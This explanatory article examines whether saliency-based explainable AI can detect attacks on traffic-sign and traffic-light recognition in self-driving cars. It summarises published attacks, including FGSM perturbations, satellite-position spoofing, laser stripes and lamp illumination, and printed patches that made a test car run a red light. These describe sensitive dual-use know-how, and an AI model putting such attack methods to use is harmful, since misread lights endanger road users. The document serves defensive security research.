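# Explainable AI as a defence against attacks on traffic-sign and traffic-light recognition in self-driving cars

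## How cars read signs and lights, and what an explanation of a reading is

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing what a neural network's decision depended on. A neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules. Self-driving cars use neural networks to read traffic signs and traffic lights in camera images. Small deliberate changes to an image or a scene can make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or a red light for a green one. One proposed defence checks the explanation, usually a map of the image regions that influenced the decision, and raises an alarm or covers a region when the map looks wrong. Researchers have tested this defence mostly on traffic signs. Research on traffic-light attacks is largely separate, and signs and lights differ enough that a result about one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

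### From camera image to driving decision

Reading a sign or light takes two steps. A network called an object detector finds each sign or light in the image and draws a box around it, and a classifier then labels what is in the box. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, split sign recognition this way, and *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly defines traffic-light recognition as detection plus classification of the light's state. Many current networks do both steps in one pass.

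Labelling a single camera frame is only one of several steps towards a driving decision. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes these steps for traffic lights in Autoware, an open-source driving system. The software first takes the lights stored in its map for the current route and projects them into the camera image, which gives rough regions to search. One network finds the exact box around the light in each region, and another classifies colours and arrows. A further step uses LiDAR (a laser range sensor) to mark lights that an object hides from the camera. The software then combines the results from all the cameras, adds any signal states received by radio, and passes the result to the planner, which decides how the car moves.

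The map also determines which light the car obeys. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) describes a Brazilian research car that starts looking for a mapped light at 100 metres. The car draws a sphere with a radius of 1.5 metres around the light's stored position and discards every detection box whose centre falls outside that sphere in the image. It then takes the light's state from the remaining box closest to a stored position. If no box remains, the car assumes that the light is there but its state is unknown, and slows down, stopping fully if necessary.

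The software then smooths its readings over several frames, which matters a good deal for judging attacks. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes the simple rules used in the older Apollo 2.0 system. When the current frame gives no certain colour, the software uses the last colour it had held with certainty for a while. It also changes any yellow that follows red back to red until green appears. *aUToLights* (Wu, Amenta and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a hidden Markov model, which holds a probability for each possible state of the light. At every frame, the model first shifts these probabilities according to how often lights change, then multiplies them by the evidence from the new image and rescales them to sum to one.

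A simplified case with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the model gives red a probability of 0.95, and lights switch between red and green with probability 0.02 per frame. The network then misreads a frame as green with confidence 0.9. Accounting for a possible switch puts red at 0.932 and green at 0.068. Multiplying by the evidence (0.1 for red, 0.9 for green) and rescaling gives red 0.60, so the output stays red. A second such misreading in the next frame raises green to 0.86, and the output changes to green.

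In tests by Wu and colleagues on about 10,000 images, this kind of tracking raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.0%. The images included hidden and flashing lights but no attacks. The system starts tracking a light only after two consecutive sightings, because Wu and colleagues assume that false boxes are sparse and evenly scattered, and so unlikely to appear twice in a row at the same spot. That assumption fits random glitches, but an attacker can break it with a printed pattern fixed to a pole, which produces its error in the same place frame after frame.

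### Why a light is not a sign

Traffic lights cover few pixels at the distances where the car has to start reacting, so any explanation of the reading is also based on few pixels. Apollo's designers wanted a range above 100 metres, so they fitted a telephoto camera, and they added a wide-angle camera for lights too close or too far to the side for the telephoto to capture.

A light also changes state, whereas a sign keeps its meaning for the whole approach. Software can therefore pool every reading of a sign from first sight to last. Pooling readings of a light delays the detection of a change. Wu and colleagues point out that when a light turns from red to green, a majority vote over the last N frames stays red until N/2 green frames have come in.

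Signs are also easier to reach than traffic lights. Pavlitska and colleagues say that signs attract so much attack research partly because a false sign or a sticker is easy to print. A traffic light usually hangs over the junction or sits high on a pole, and its lamps emit their own light, so a sticker on its face is a poor option. An attacker has to use something else, such as a printed patch mounted under the light.

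Self-driving cars often carry a map of where the traffic lights are. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, mapped more than four thousand lights at Google, along with what each light controls. Such a map stops an attacker from faking a light in an unmapped place if the system discards detections that don't match the map. The system of Wu and colleagues deliberately keeps them, because maps go out of date. The map can't help a car detect that it has misread the colour of a real light, because it doesn't store what the light is showing. Other sensors can't help with this either. Fairfield and Urmson note that cars can perceive the state of a standard light only visually, and Pavlitska and colleagues make the same point about signs. In Autoware's design, the only independent check is a radio message from the signal.

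The consequences of hiding an object also differ. In the car of Possatti and colleagues, hiding a mapped light makes the car stop, which is a nuisance and perhaps a hazard to traffic behind, but does not make it run a red light. When a stop sign is hidden, the car has no indication that it is missing unless the map contains it. Autoware's perception design has no component for reading signs, so its planner presumably gets sign information from the map. The effect of a sign attack on the road therefore depends heavily on the vehicle, which most sign experiments do not model.

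### The benchmark behind most sign results

Thirteen of the nineteen attack studies that Pavlitska and colleagues tabulate use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains 51,839 sign images in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012) how they built it from about ten hours of video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. Their paper gives 51,840 images, one more than the released set. They kept thirty images from the approach to each of more than 1,700 physical signs. The signs in the images measure from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels.

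A committee of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, reached 99.46% accuracy in the 2011 competition, compared with an average of 98.84% for 32 people and 99.22% for the best of them. The official leaderboard at the Institut für Neuroinformatik lists a later network at 99.71%.

Results on GTSRB show only how well a defence works for a classifier reading single daytime images. Each image is already cropped, with the sign in the middle and a margin of about 10%, so the results don't cover the object detector. All the video was recorded in daytime. The test images are shuffled, so a defence can't smooth its readings over successive frames.

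The winning committee made errors even without an attack, and a defence has to cope with these too. One diamond-shaped right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of them. The committee failed on the half of that sign's images in which overexposure had washed out the yellow centre. Stallkamp and colleagues trace a few other errors to reflections and graffiti, though people read these images easily.

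### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial input is an image or scene that someone has changed to make a neural network misread it. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

A digital attack changes the image file or the camera stream, while a physical attack changes the scene itself and must work at different distances, viewing angles and light levels. Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021) describe two attacks on a sign recogniser in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*. In the first, a faint change to every pixel of a street image made the system report more than 100 signs where there were two. In the second, a sticker-like pattern on a "keep right" sign made the system read it as "priority road". A visible pattern like this, confined to one area of the scene, is called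 an adversarial patch. Attackers usually turn a digital attack into a physical one by printing a patch.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may still be able to submit images and observe the labels. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an early black-box attack on GTSRB in which the attackers trained a substitute network on the observed labels, attacked the substitute, and found that the same images fooled the original. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of both the recogniser and the defence.

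Papers define "white-box" attacks differently. *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) uses the term only when the attacker knows both the network and the defence, and calls an attack "grey-box" when the attacker knows only the network. Most other authors would call that grey-box attack white-box. The difference matters when testing a defence, because an attacker who does not know about the defence will not try to evade it.

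The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest white-box attack and turns up in many of the defence experiments on signs. Khan and colleagues credit it to Goodfellow and colleagues and write it as

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big[\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here x is the original image, x′ the manipulated one, y the correct label and θ the network's weights. J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

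Tiny changes to the pixel values are enough because they all increase the loss. For small ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient entries. A colour crop of 48 by 48 pixels, the size the winning GTSRB committee used, has 6,912 such entries, so changes too faint to notice individually can together change the label. Khan and colleagues print an example in which a stop sign still looks like a stop sign, but the classifier outputs "merge".

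FGSM spreads its change over the whole image, while a patch concentrates it in one place. A defence that looks for a suspicious region can therefore find a patch, but FGSM creates no such region, so any trace of it has to appear in the overall shape of the explanation.

### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A saliency map shows how much each image region contributed to a network's decision, normally as a heat map laid over the image. The most common way to compute one in this field is Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017.

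Grad-CAM works on the inside of a convolutional network. Such a network slides many small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and yᶜ for the score of class c, say "stop sign". Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the score over the Z cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

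$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells are enough to do this by hand. Let the maps and their gradients be

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

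The first set of gradients averages to 8/4 = 2 and the second to −4/4 = −1. So the pattern in the first map counts for "stop sign" and the pattern in the second counts against it. The weighted sum and its positive part are

$$2A^1 - A^2=\begin{pmatrix}7&1\\0&-3\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ L=\begin{pmatrix}7&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Stretched back to the size of the image, this map glows in the top left corner, faintly in the top right and nowhere else.

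The example also shows that Grad-CAM's last step deletes evidence against the class, in this case the bottom right cell, which had the strongest activity in either map. If an attack suppresses the evidence for a red light rather than adding evidence for a green one, that step may delete much of the attack's effect.

The map also depends on the class it is computed for. A defence in a moving car does not have the true label, so it has to use the label the network chose, even if that label is wrong. The map is coarse as well: in a layer that shrinks the image 32-fold in each direction, a traffic light of 32 by 32 pixels occupies a single cell, so the map can show that the light mattered but not which lamp did. This is less of a problem for a GTSRB crop, because the sign fills most of it. A saliency check tuned on sign crops therefore cannot be assumed to work unchanged on distant lights.

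### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, works without access to the inside of the network. It divides the image into patches of similar colour and texture, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the class score for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The explanation is the amount that each patch adds to or subtracts from the score in this sum. LIME takes a lot of computing time, since one explanation can require hundreds of runs of the network. It can also give somewhat different explanations for the same image, because the copies are random, so an attack detector that flags unusual explanations has to allow for this variation.

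SHAP, introduced by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are image regions and the payoff is the class score. Suppose a speed-limit sign scores 0.9 when both its ring and its digits are visible, 0.5 with only the ring, 0.3 with only the digits and 0.1 with neither. Adding the ring first raises the score by 0.4, and adding it after the digits raises it by 0.6, so the ring's share is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives the digits 0.3. The shares always sum to the difference between the scores with every region visible and with none, here 0.8, which LIME doesn't guarantee. With many regions there are too many orderings to compute, so practical versions estimate the average. The shares also depend on what replaces a missing region, such as grey or blur.

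### The defensive idea and its hidden premise

Most defences do not use explanations. Khan and colleagues list the usual ones as retraining the network on manipulated images, cleaning or filtering the input, and combining the outputs of several networks by vote. Results on traffic lights were discouraging when they wrote. In the study of colour recognition they cite, retraining and a second hardening technique lowered the attack success rate in only one of the combinations tried. Checking the explanation is attractive partly because it does not require changing the network.

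The defence assumes that a network that reads a stop sign correctly bases the reading on the sign's shape and lettering. If so, when an attacker forces another label, the decision must depend on something else. The saliency map should then show a bright spot on a sticker, or a diffuse smear instead of the usual compact blob.

This holds only if a manipulated input changes the explanation in a way that ordinary noise, weather and dirt do not. An attack might change the label but not the saliency map, particularly since the network that the attacker has fooled also produces the explanation, and an adaptive attacker can target both. The map might also change easily for harmless reasons. The overexposed right-of-way sign in GTSRB had lost the yellow centre that marks its class, so its saliency map would probably look abnormal too. An alarm there would arguably be useful, because the reading was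 wrong, but it would not be evidence of an attack. A test that compares manipulated images with clean, sharp ones cannot show whether ordinary noise, weather and dirt change the map in the same way as an attack. NoiseCAM, a saliency method for telling random noise from an attack, is one attempt to address this problem.

How far the premise must hold depends on the task. Detecting an attack means deciding, for each image and within a fraction of a second, whether to distrust the reading. Both halves of the premise have to hold for this, and the car still needs a sensible response to an alarm. Repairing an input means covering the suspicious region and reading the image again. The saliency map must then also mark the right location, because a mistake can hide the sign the car needs. Auditing a model after a failure is much less demanding, since an engineer has hours to work, can compare several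 explanation methods, and already knows that something went wrong. A saliency map that is useful in an audit may be worthless as an alarm, and papers that show a handful of striking heat maps support, at most, using the maps for audits.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that cause the misreading a study counts as success. If an attacker tries 125 manipulated sign images and the system mislabels 100 of them, the rate is 80%. Studies may count any wrong label or only a chosen one, and may require the error in one frame or in ten consecutive frames, so their rates can be compared only after checking how each study defines success.

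For the defence, suppose researchers mix those 100 successful attacks with 1,000 clean images and run an attack detector, the separate check that labels an input as manipulated or not. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of manipulated inputs that the attack detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are manipulated, here 90 of 140, or 64%. Of the attacker's 125 attempts, 10 still succeed without an alarm, so the defence cuts the effective success rate from 80% to 8%.

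Precision is the figure to treat most carefully, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test, and on the road they would be rare. If 10 of 100,000 images were manipulated, the same attack detector would catch 9 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.2%. The 5% false-alarm rate does not depend on how common attacks are, but at the 54 frames a second that the pipeline of Wu and colleagues handles, it would produce two to three false alarms every second, unless smoothing the alarms reduced that number.

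All these figures also depend on the alarm threshold the researchers choose. ROC AUC, which doesn't require a threshold, is the chance that the attack detector gives a random manipulated input a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two manipulated images score 0.9 and 0.6 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the manipulated image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

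A detector can have a high ROC AUC and still be useless as an alarm. If 5% of clean images, perhaps those with glare or dirt, score above every manipulated image and the other 95% score below them all, the ROC AUC is 0.95. But any threshold that catches an attack also flags that 5% of clean images.

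## How attacks on traffic-light recognition are simulated

A simulated attack starts from a threat scenario, which specifies what the attacker wants and knows, how they reach the system, and what the car is doing at the time. These choices determine much of the result. In different student experiments, Apollo's traffic-light classifier has withstood attack, failed only in certain weather, or failed in almost any weather.

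### One red light, followed through the choices

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a single traffic light. The light is red, other cars are crossing, and an attacker wants the car to drive on.

The attacker could try to make the car read red as green, read green as red, miss a real light, or detect one that isn't there. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts such errors by what the car does next. Reading green as red, yellow or unlit leaves the car stuck at the light. Disabling recognition altogether probably has the same effect if the car has the light on its map. Only reading red as green sends the car into cross traffic, so hiding the red light would not help an attacker who wants that result.

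Faking a green light away from the real one does little for an attacker if the software searches only around the mapped positions of traffic lights. Wang, Yao and colleagues tried faking a light in 2021 with infrared, which some car cameras register but people cannot see. Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* that this method needs a structure resembling a traffic light near the junction, which pedestrians or officials would easily recognise as a fake.

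Simulated attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which change to the scene pushes the network towards "green". Yan and colleagues assume less access. Their attacker cannot touch the target car, but can buy the same model of car, study its camera and drive through the junction beforehand to film the light. They treat this as a black-box attack, although it still gives the attacker a lot of access, since they can try any number of images on a copy of the system.

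The attacker also needs a way to get false evidence into the image. Editing the camera stream requires breaking into the car's computer, and an attacker who can do that could presumably interfere with the brakes instead. From outside the car, the attacker can shine a laser into the camera or the lamp housing, send false satellite-positioning signals, or fix a printed board under the light. The choice of method also affects what an explanation could reveal. A saliency map might expose a board because the false evidence is beside the light, whereas a laser puts it on the light itself, where the evidence for a correct reading also appears.

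Speed and distance then determine whether a misreading does any harm. A car that travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 7), or about 7 metres, to stop. If the software recovers the correct red reading 10 metres before the stop line, the attack causes only an unpleasant stop. If it recovers at 5 metres, the car crosses the line at about 20 km/h and stops 2 metres beyond it. A false green that lasts from 60 to 30 metres before the line is harmless, however many frames it covers.

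The last choice is what to count as a successful attack. The loosest criterion is a single misread frame. A stricter one is a run of misread frames long enough to overcome smoothing, and the strictest is that the car enters the junction on red. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) propose a two-camera framework for signs and lights in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, and criticise current work for neglecting continuity over time. That criticism applies to most of the traffic-light studies that use stored images.

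### Changing stored images

In the simplest experiments, researchers edit an image's pixels and feed the result to a classifier. Wan, Han and colleagues did this in 2020 with networks trained on 477 synthetic images from the CARLA driving simulator, labelled red, yellow or green. They tried four methods. One changes a single pixel, one shifts or rotates the image, one searches for a small change using only the labels that the network returns, and one uses the network's gradients to find such a change. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study.

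Pavlitska and colleagues regard this threat model as unworkable on a road, with good reason. The experiment used no object detector or real images, and each change worked only on the image the attackers had computed it for. In the junction scenario, the attacker would need a new change for every frame as the car approached. The study can still show that a colour classifier for lights has the same basic weakness as a sign classifier.

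Four student projects at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore attacked a real system's classifier, Apollo's, and their results conflict:

- *Adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle* used FGSM and found that the model held up.
- *FGSM attacks on traffic light recognition of the apollo autonomous driving system* (2021) found the model fairly robust in normal conditions, but easy to fool with almost invisible changes in bright and rainy ones.
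- *Universal adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle* (2021) used a single pattern meant to work on many images, and the model failed in conditions other than daylight.
- Cheong (2023), in *Adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle (part 2)*, again used FGSM successfully and found that time of day, rain and fog generally made no difference.

The projects may have used different model versions or attack strengths, and as student work they are weaker evidence than the conference papers. Still, their disagreement is a reason for caution about tests run under a single condition. Cheong also reports that Apollo's existing safeguards were generally ineffective against the attack.

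In *SITAR* (2024), Yang and Yang targeted Apollo's whole recognition pipeline rather than the classifier alone. The pipeline runs from map-based search regions through an object detector to a colour classifier. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the attack used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and trims the total change back to a fixed limit after each one. Yang and Yang applied it to every pixel of 400 selected Apollo images.

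Including the object detector makes the test more realistic, but the study defines success very broadly. It counted an attack as successful if the attack suppressed the detection, if the box no longer overlapped the true light, or if the predicted colour was wrong. The first two outcomes would normally make the car at the junction stop. Because the success rate pools all three, readers cannot tell how often red became green, which is the only outcome that matters to the attacker in that scenario.

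### Moving the search region

An attacker can also make a car run a red light without altering the image. In *Fooling Perception via Location*, Tang, Shen and Chen (2021) exploited the way Apollo uses a map and the car's estimated position to choose which region of the image to search for a traffic light. If false satellite signals shift the estimated position sideways, the search region shifts too.

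Tang and colleagues ran Apollo in a driving simulator on a road with two junctions in view, the first light red and the second green. At the right offset, the search region excluded the near red light but still contained the far green one, and the car drove through the first junction on red. This attack succeeded in all five runs at the best setting. When the near light was green, a larger offset left the region empty, and the car stopped unnecessarily. This second attack also succeeded in every run at the best setting.

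The attack counted as successful if it caused a wrong driving decision, so it was tested in a closed loop, where the car's movement changed what the camera captured next. This exposed limits that stored images could not show. If the false signal began too late, the car had already committed to stopping. If it began too early, the car kept correcting for a position error that did not exist and could steer off the road before reaching the junction.

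Two simplifications made the attack easier. Tang and colleagues fed the false positions directly into the software instead of transmitting radio signals, and they assumed a car that locates itself by satellite alone. They acknowledge that most highly automated cars also use LiDAR to locate themselves. Earlier attacks had shifted the position estimates of such combined systems by as much as 10 metres, but Tang and colleagues had not yet tried that method on traffic lights.

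This case is difficult for explanation-based defences because the network correctly reads a real green light, so its saliency map should look normal. The attacker instead exploits the map check, which otherwise protects the car against invented lights.

### Laser light in the camera

Yan and colleagues used real optics to study an attack in which a pulsed laser shines into the camera lens. Most car cameras expose the image row by row, so the laser can colour some rows and leave the rest unchanged, producing a coloured stripe across the picture. The attacker wants this stripe to overlap the traffic light and change its apparent colour without hiding the light, because the object detector must still find it. These two requirements conflict, and in many of the study's attempts no light was detected at all.

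The researchers first added simulated stripes to 240 street photographs containing 248 red and 250 green lights that Apollo had read correctly. For each light, they tried many settings and kept the most effective one. They then set up a real laser and a real traffic light on a rooftop, with five cameras and two recognition systems, Apollo's and a model written for a public competition run by the company Nexar.

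| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes, best setting for each light | 18% | 34% |
| Real laser, average over cameras and systems | 21% | 45% |
| Real laser, most vulnerable camera | 30% | 86% |

With the real laser, the systems failed to find the light in a further 35% of the red-to-green attempts and 27% of the green-to-red ones. The simulation was a fair guide to the hardware, as it roughly predicted both success rates and correctly showed that the dangerous change, red to green, was harder to cause. This agreement is only limited evidence, because the two tests used different scenes and the simulated figures come from the best setting for each light.

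The results behind these averages also varied widely between combinations of camera and software. With one smartphone camera, the attack turned red to green in 4% of attempts against Apollo and 60% against the Nexar model. With a small development-board camera, the Nexar model failed to detect the red light in every attempt but never detected a green one. A single success rate for the laser attack would therefore be a poor predictor of how often it would work against a particular car.

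To test a changing scene, Yan and colleagues drove a car at 5 to 20 km/h towards or away from a light 30 metres ahead. The false colour persisted across consecutive frames in 23 of 27 trials (85%). This rate isn't directly comparable with the much lower rooftop rates, because a trial counted as a success if the false reading held over successive frames for part of it. Yan and colleagues don't separate the two directions in this figure either.

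In the best runs, the false colour lasted for more than a second, easily long enough to defeat smoothing that fails after two or three wrong frames. At 20 km/h, a car travels 5 to 6 metres in one second and needs about 2 metres to brake hard to a stop. A one-second false green would therefore take the car over the stop line only if the false signal appeared at the very end of the approach.

The laser in these trials sat inside the car, next to the camera, so nobody had to aim it. Yan and colleagues tested aiming separately, from the roadside, and report that the attack can work on a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away. They examined the consequences for driving in a separate simulation. There is some evidence for each part of the attack, but none for the red-light scenario as a whole, in which a distant attacker tracks a car that then enters the junction.

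### Laser light in the lamp

Bhupathiraju and colleagues avoided the aiming problem by pointing the laser at the stationary traffic light. In older lights, the mirror behind the incandescent bulb scatters the laser light through the housing, making an unlit lamp appear to be on. An attacker could stand beside the junction and would not need to match any camera's timing.

The researchers tested three classifiers: Apollo's, Autoware's and one they trained on LISA, a dataset of American traffic lights. They left out the object detector. In an indoor test with the camera moving towards the light at 2.6 km/h, an infrared laser made the LISA classifier classify red as green in 86% of frames and green as red in every frame.

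The three classifiers behaved differently in stationary tests. Apollo's classified red as green under both visible and infrared laser light, while the LISA classifier did so only under infrared. Autoware's sometimes changed a plain red to "red, right arrow", but it never turned a working red light green according to the paper's results tables, which contradict a sentence in the text saying that a green laser did this to all three models. The paper's headline rate of 86% therefore applies only to one network, one kind of laser and a slow walking pace.

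Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that turning green into red generally needed less laser power than the reverse, which agrees with the results of Yan and colleagues. Apollo was an exception, as its green readings were harder to disturb. They note that the room was dim compared with daylight, so stronger lasers might be necessary outdoors. They also note that the method depends on reflectors and that they tested it only on an incandescent light, not on the LED lights that are gradually replacing this type.

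When an attacker lights a second lamp on a working signal, two lamps appear lit at once, which is unusual. Software could check for this without a saliency map, but it would have to allow for legitimate combinations, such as red with yellow or a red disc beside a green arrow.

### A printed patch under the light

A patch is probably the most practical of these attacks for someone without optical equipment, and it is also the one a saliency-based defence is best able to detect. Pavlitska and colleagues say theirs is the first patch attack on traffic-light detectors. They put the patch directly beneath the light, where people often attach posters to the pole.

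The researchers could make lights vanish and false lights appear in digital tests, but they set these goals aside because a stored map exposes a missing light and invented lights give implausible readings. They chose label flipping instead, which aims to make the network report the wrong colour while still finding the light in the right place. The paper says it concentrates on turning green into red, which it rates as more critical, but its method and experiments turn red into green, so the stated direction is probably a mistake.

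The goal has a compact definition. Write D for the object detector and A(p, x) for the image x with the patch p pasted under each light. The attacker wants

$$D\big(A(p,x)\big)=\big\{(b_i,\ s_i',\ m(k_i))\big\}$$

where bᵢ is the true box around light i, kᵢ is its true class, and m is the rule that changes the class, here from red to green. The confidence sᵢ′ may be anything that the software still accepts. The box has to stay where it is while the label changes. The attack is also universal, meaning that the same patch p must work for every image x, unlike the changes that Wan and colleagues computed one image at a time.

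Unlike a sign, a traffic light changes colour while the patch stays in place, so the patch has to work on red without causing problems on green. To train such a patch, the researchers rewarded it for making the network predict the wrong label while still placing the bounding box correctly. They also favoured smooth colour transitions that a printer can reproduce, and penalised large green areas, which the network might otherwise mistake for a separate light.

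The digital tests used two versions of YOLO, a family of one-pass object detectors, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Average light, in pixels | Lights per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD | 4 | 5,093 | 8,334 | 11 × 23 | 1.9 |
| LISA | 7 | 12,775 | 3,348 | 35 × 56 | 3.0 |
| HDTLR | 16 | 4,188 | 1,098 | 20 × 55 | 2.2 |
| DTLD | 20 | 28,525 | 12,453 | 16 × 51 | 7.0 |

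BSTLD was the easiest to attack, perhaps because it has only four classes to confuse. On LISA and HDTLR, the patch sometimes made the network miss the light or detect one on the patch itself. When an image contained several lights, the attack worked better on the larger ones. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. A patch trained to make the network read red arrows as green also disrupted its recognition of other green arrows, since the symbols look alike.

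Pavlitska and colleagues describe the attack as strong on all four datasets, but they publish no attack success rates. Without these, readers cannot tell whether the patch flipped half of the red lights or nearly all of them, how much more vulnerable YOLOv7 was, or how the patch compares with the lasers. The examples show that a single pattern beside a light can change the light's label and can also have other effects.

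### From the screen to a construction-site light

For the first physical trial, the group used a mobile traffic light of the kind that controls one-way traffic at roadworks. They labelled 388 photographs of it, half showing red and half green, and compared, with no patch present, six networks trained on BSTLD. Average precision, which measures both finding and labelling and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.232 to 0.997 for the red light. The researchers chose the best network, a YOLOv7 model, because a weaker one would have missed many red lights even without a patch, and those misses could have been mistaken for successful attacks.

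They printed the patches, placed them under the light outdoors, took photographs from 2 to 10 metres away and judged the results by eye. At these distances the light looked much larger than in the training data, and the network reliably detected it only from more than 6 metres away. The smallest patch stopped suppressing the network's recognition of red as distance grew, while the two larger patches performed about equally well.

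In digital tests, a patch trained to keep the box in place made a red light register as green. When printed, the same kind of patch suppressed the red reading but did not produce a green one. In the junction scenario, the digital result would make the car cross on red, while the printed result would make it slow down.

Pavlitska and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out why. The printed patch trained without the box requirement had an area of strong saliency for green near its top edge. The patch trained with the requirement had no salient region, yet it still suppressed the red light. They conclude that the requirement prevents the network from falsely detecting a green light but doesn't affect how the patch suppresses red.

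The second patch is more troubling for a defence, because a check that looks for a bright spot outside the traffic light would probably find the first patch but miss the second, even though both interfere with recognition. Part of the reason may be that Grad-CAM's last step discards evidence against a class. These findings rest on only a few maps, inspected by people who already knew where the patch was. The maps were used to audit an attack, and nobody measured how often they would have raised an alarm.

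### The drive with ATLAS

In the last trial, Pavlitska and colleagues tested the patch on a self-driving research car based on an Audi Q5. They used the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's closed test area, which has fixed traffic lights. The car's software, ATLAS, runs separate YOLO models on two camera streams, then combines their detections with the map and earlier frames to determine which light applies to the car. The attackers trained their patches on images of three lights at the same site, so they had far more than general knowledge of the task.

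ATLAS blocked most of the errors that the patch could cause in the network. It discarded lights that the network detected where none existed, and when the network missed a real light, ATLAS always reported its state as "unknown". At junctions with several lights for the same lane, a patch under one of them did not change the result, because the unaffected light overrode the false reading. The attack could still succeed only at the single-light junction.

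The patch's effect depended on the weather. Under a bright, clear sky, it only slightly lowered confidence that the light was red. Under cloud, it sometimes changed the label from red to green. At medium distances, the label changed reliably enough for the car to hold its speed and run the red light.

At less than 7 metres, ATLAS sometimes recognised the correct state again but then lost it, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. At less than 2 metres, ATLAS always recognised the red light, but the car could no longer stop at the line and stopped inside the junction. A test on single frames would have recorded these last readings as correct, even though they came too late, as in the braking example above.

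The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so no figures support the terms "reliable" and "inconsistent". It also states that the distance to the light varied between 1 and 7 metres, which conflicts with its own account of successful flips from further away. The drive shows that a printed patch can make this car run a red light under some conditions, but not how often it would do so.

Two of the training aims that had helped earlier, keeping the box in place and limiting the green area, did not produce successful attacks in this setting. The researchers dropped the first as unnecessary because ATLAS tolerates small errors in the position of a box. The patches that worked looked more like traffic lights than those trained on the datasets. This may help people spot them, but it could also make a saliency map harder to interpret, since a network normally responds to things that resemble a light.

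### Would an attacker have the network?

Pavlitska and colleagues give their attacker the network's design, weights and data. This seems a fair way to test a defence, because one that withstands a fully informed attacker should withstand most others. Secrecy is also a weak protection. Apollo and Autoware are open-source, an attacker can buy a car and study it, and the early GTSRB experiment with a substitute network showed that an attack computed on one network can fool another. The attackers in both laser studies also succeeded without the weights, although they could try images on a copy of the system.

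White-box access is a much less convincing basis for estimating danger on the road. Physical attacks on signs have a longer history, but even there, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) observe in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that researchers have generally tested academic models, so the effect on commercial systems is largely unclear. The traffic-light studies have the same gap. Yan and colleagues used a camera believed to be the one in Tesla cars, but paired it with open-source recognition software. Pavlitska and colleagues report no test of whether a patch trained on one network also works against another.

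In the ATLAS drive, complete knowledge of the network was not enough for a reliable attack. The researchers had trained the patch against YOLO, but the car acted on the output of ATLAS. An attacker who also trained against ATLAS's map and smoothing stages might do better, so the mixed result does not prove that those stages are secure.

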